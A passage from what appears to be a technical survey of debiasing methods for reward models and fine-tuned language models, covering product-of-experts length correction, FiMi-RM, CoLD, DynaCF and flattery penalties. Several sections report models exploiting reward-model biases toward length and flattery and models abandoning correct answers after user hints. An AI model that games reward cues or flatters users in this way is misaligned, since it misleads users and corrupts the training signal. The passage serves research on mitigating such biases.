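If people prefer the longer answer in 80 of 100 such pairs, ordinary training starts with a net push of 30 towards longer answers, while PoE starts with none. With two answers, PoE can change only the size of the update from each pair, whereas with three labels it also changes the direction.

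On Anthropic's data the correction should be mild. A bias-only expert whose only input is which answer is longer would minimize its loss by giving the longer answer a probability of 0.58. If the main expert gives both answers equal probability, the gradient on its score difference would then have size 0.42 when the longer answer is preferred and 0.58 when the shorter one is, instead of 0.50 in both cases.

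### The length expert of Shen and colleagues

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) were early to apply PoE to reward models. They trained a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a bias-only expert with 560 million at the same time, and used only the main expert during reinforcement learning.

The bias-only expert reads the whole text and is not given its length as a number. Random noise added to the word vectors disrupts the meaning, and the expert trains at a higher learning rate. The researchers expect a small, noisy model to pick up coarse patterns such as length. Their printed formula takes the logarithm of each expert's reward, which is undefined for the negative rewards in their results. They probably meant to add the two experts' scores, as above.

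Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model raised the average length of the Alpaca model's answers from 513 to 689. With the PoE reward model, the average rose to 586, an increase about 60% smaller. For the two other language models, the ordinary reward model raised the average by only 11 and 35, and PoE roughly halved those increases. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for the one built on LLaMA. The researchers say the method may not completely eliminate length bias.

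Counting ties as half, human judges preferred the PoE-trained model's answers to the ordinarily trained model's 57.5% of the time, and to those of the model before any reinforcement learning 54.2% of the time. These comparisons used a limited number of samples.

It isn't clear that the second expert learned mainly length. In one ablation its accuracy was about 66.6%, almost the same as the main expert's 67.5%. Always choosing the longer answer would score about 58% on Zhao, Cai and colleagues' version of the data, so an expert that scores 66.6% must have learned a good deal more than length. But an appendix reports 56.4% for a 560-million-parameter expert, which would be consistent with relying on length. The 66.6% and 56.4% figures probably come from experts of different sizes.

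In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retested the method on reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. For each problem, the reward model picked the best of 16 solutions written by a language model. Each cell gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over two test sets, followed by their average length.

| Reward model | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Muggle-Math-13B |
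|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% / 440 | 48.2% / 445 | 44.8% / 350 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 58.2% / 398 | 48.4% / 381 | 44.7% / 328 |
| PoE of Shen and colleagues | 59.2% / 369 | 46.3% / 391 | 43.9% / 320 |
| CoLD | 61.5% / 258 | 49.3% / 308 | 45.9% / 276 |

PoE shortened the chosen solutions every time but lowered accuracy for two of the three language models. Subtracting a fixed amount per token worked about as well and needs no second model. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who applied PoE to single steps although Shen and colleagues designed it for whole answers. CoLD also trains a bias estimator on noisy input but, unlike the classic recipe, keeps it after training and subtracts its output from the score.

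### Components that see only the cue

FiMi-RM, the method of Zhao, Cai and colleagues, has a truer bias-only model, because its only input is the number of tokens in the answer. They train an ordinary reward model first, then fit the small model to predict its scores from length. After that, the two take turns training. The reward model's loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + |\rho(r, \hat{r})|$$

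where r is the reward, r̂ is the small model's prediction and ρ is the correlation between them. The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, so a fixed penalty per token would over-correct long answers.

The table shows accuracy on preference pairs. The last column is d′, the measure of discrimination used above for PAWS and HANS. It is calculated from the two accuracies by treating "picks the longer answer" as the response.

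| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | All pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 1.04 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 0.81 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 0.92 |

For Qwen, the method only removed the tilt towards longer answers. For Gemma, it also seems to have improved discrimination a little.

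Removing the bias from a reward model is still useful, because the language model will exploit that bias. When each reward model chose the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM raised the win rate against fixed reference answers from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, with a correction for its preference for long answers. The chosen answers were also 16% shorter for Qwen and 31% shorter for Gemma.

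Format and flattery are harder than length to reduce to one number. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict the cue from the reward model's internal representation, and penalize the reward model when the network succeeds. This method is closer to the adversarial removal that Belinkov and colleagues tried on NLI than to PoE. Li, Cheng and colleagues apply it to length, format and flattery, and object that the approach of Shen and colleagues works only for cues that can be expressed as a single number. However, they incorrectly describe that approach as a second output that predicts length.

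*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores on a written rubric, with a separate coefficient for flattery that makes this cue's contribution visible. When the model was fitted to preferences that Gemma had produced under a written constitution, the coefficient came out positive, although the constitution discourages flattery. A developer can penalize flattery by making the coefficient negative. Larger penalties reduced the difference between the ratings the same content received when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it.

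Without such a correction, flattery remains common in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model that had favored the right answer switched after the user suggested a wrong one. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 51.0% across four question sets. Deleting an "agreement" direction from the model's internal representation often lowered the rate, but it raised another model's rate on mathematics questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

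### Reweighting preference pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reweight preference pairs without a bias-only model. They use simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the preferred answer while keeping its content. If the edit changes the current reward model's score difference a lot, or reverses it, the pair gets a lower weight:

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

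Here, s is the average change in the score difference plus a penalty for reversals. An average change of 0.4 without reversals gives a weight of 0.6.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues don't reliably indicate quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. The gains depended on updating the weights during training. With weights computed once before training, the Qwen3-4B model scored 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

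The failed weights came from a reward model that had not yet been trained and, unlike a bias-only model, had not learned the cues. This result therefore doesn't refute the classic two-stage recipe, even though that recipe also fixes its weights in advance.

### Fine-tuning generative models

If a generative model's answer is a single word, such as "entailment", the earlier formulas apply unchanged to the probabilities of the label words. For longer text, a developer could multiply the two models' probabilities at every word, but a weak language model used as the bias-only model also predicts grammar and common phrases. The main model would probably learn these badly and write poorly without the weak model. The studies closest to the classic methods avoid this problem by training the language model as a classifier.

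In *EDGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adapters, which keep a model's original weights fixed and train a small correction. They planted "!!" in SNLI hypotheses as a cue for entailment and grouped the test examples by label and by whether they contained "!!". The table gives accuracy on the worst group with the stronger of two planted cues. Their method, EDGE, has no bias-only model. It computes a second gradient that emphasizes examples that are already easy for the model, and subtracts the part that differs from the ordinary gradient's direction.

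| Training method | RoBERTa-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 64.2% |
| "REW", apparently reweighting | 74.8% | 64.6% |
| "LM", apparently learned-mixin | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| EDGE | 77.4% | 65.0% |

The classic methods gained at most 1.3 points. Both models date from 2019 and are about as large as BERT, so the experiment tests low-rank adapters but not large models.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two newer models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on MNLI examples reduced to two labels and selected so that high word overlap went with entailment in up to 99% of them. At 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on test data with the same cue and 81.1% on balanced data, while Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%.

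Singh then penalized alignment between the last-layer directions that encode the label and the overlap. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. On a sentiment task with capital letters as the planted cue, both models also gained exactly 10.0 points. Four identical gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and all runs used one random seed, so the result needs replication.

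Work on larger instruction-tuned models mostly changes the training examples and has no bias-only model. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) trains low-rank adapters for models of up to 70 billion parameters on a few hundred examples that pair a biased prompt with an unbiased response. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds claims such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions and makes them uninformative by having them point to the right answer half the time. It uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalize following a false claim. Accuracy of Qwen3-4B under misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. This works because the researchers insert the cue and can balance it, whereas a bias-only model is meant for cues already in the data.

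### The classic cues in large models

None of these studies trains a 2026 frontier model against a bias-only model. Shen et al. and Zhao, Cai et al. used reward models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Evidence that newer models still follow the overlap cue comes mostly from fine-tuned models. Singh's models learned the cue when the data favored it, and the LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI stayed below chance on the bias-conflicting half of HANS. Large models also lose accuracy on MB-Ben, where several simple cues point the same way. These results don't show how often a frontier model would follow overlap or hypothesis cues when someone asks it an NLI question. Such a model has not been fitted directly to the habits of MNLI's crowd workers, so it may rely on these cues less.

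Cues in the prompt still mislead language models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt includes a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In most of the models they tested, four kinds of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, the components that move information between words. The heads already played this role after pretraining, and fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples was enough to activate them in chats. Because none of those examples contained a hint, a bias-only model fitted to them would have had no such cue to discount.
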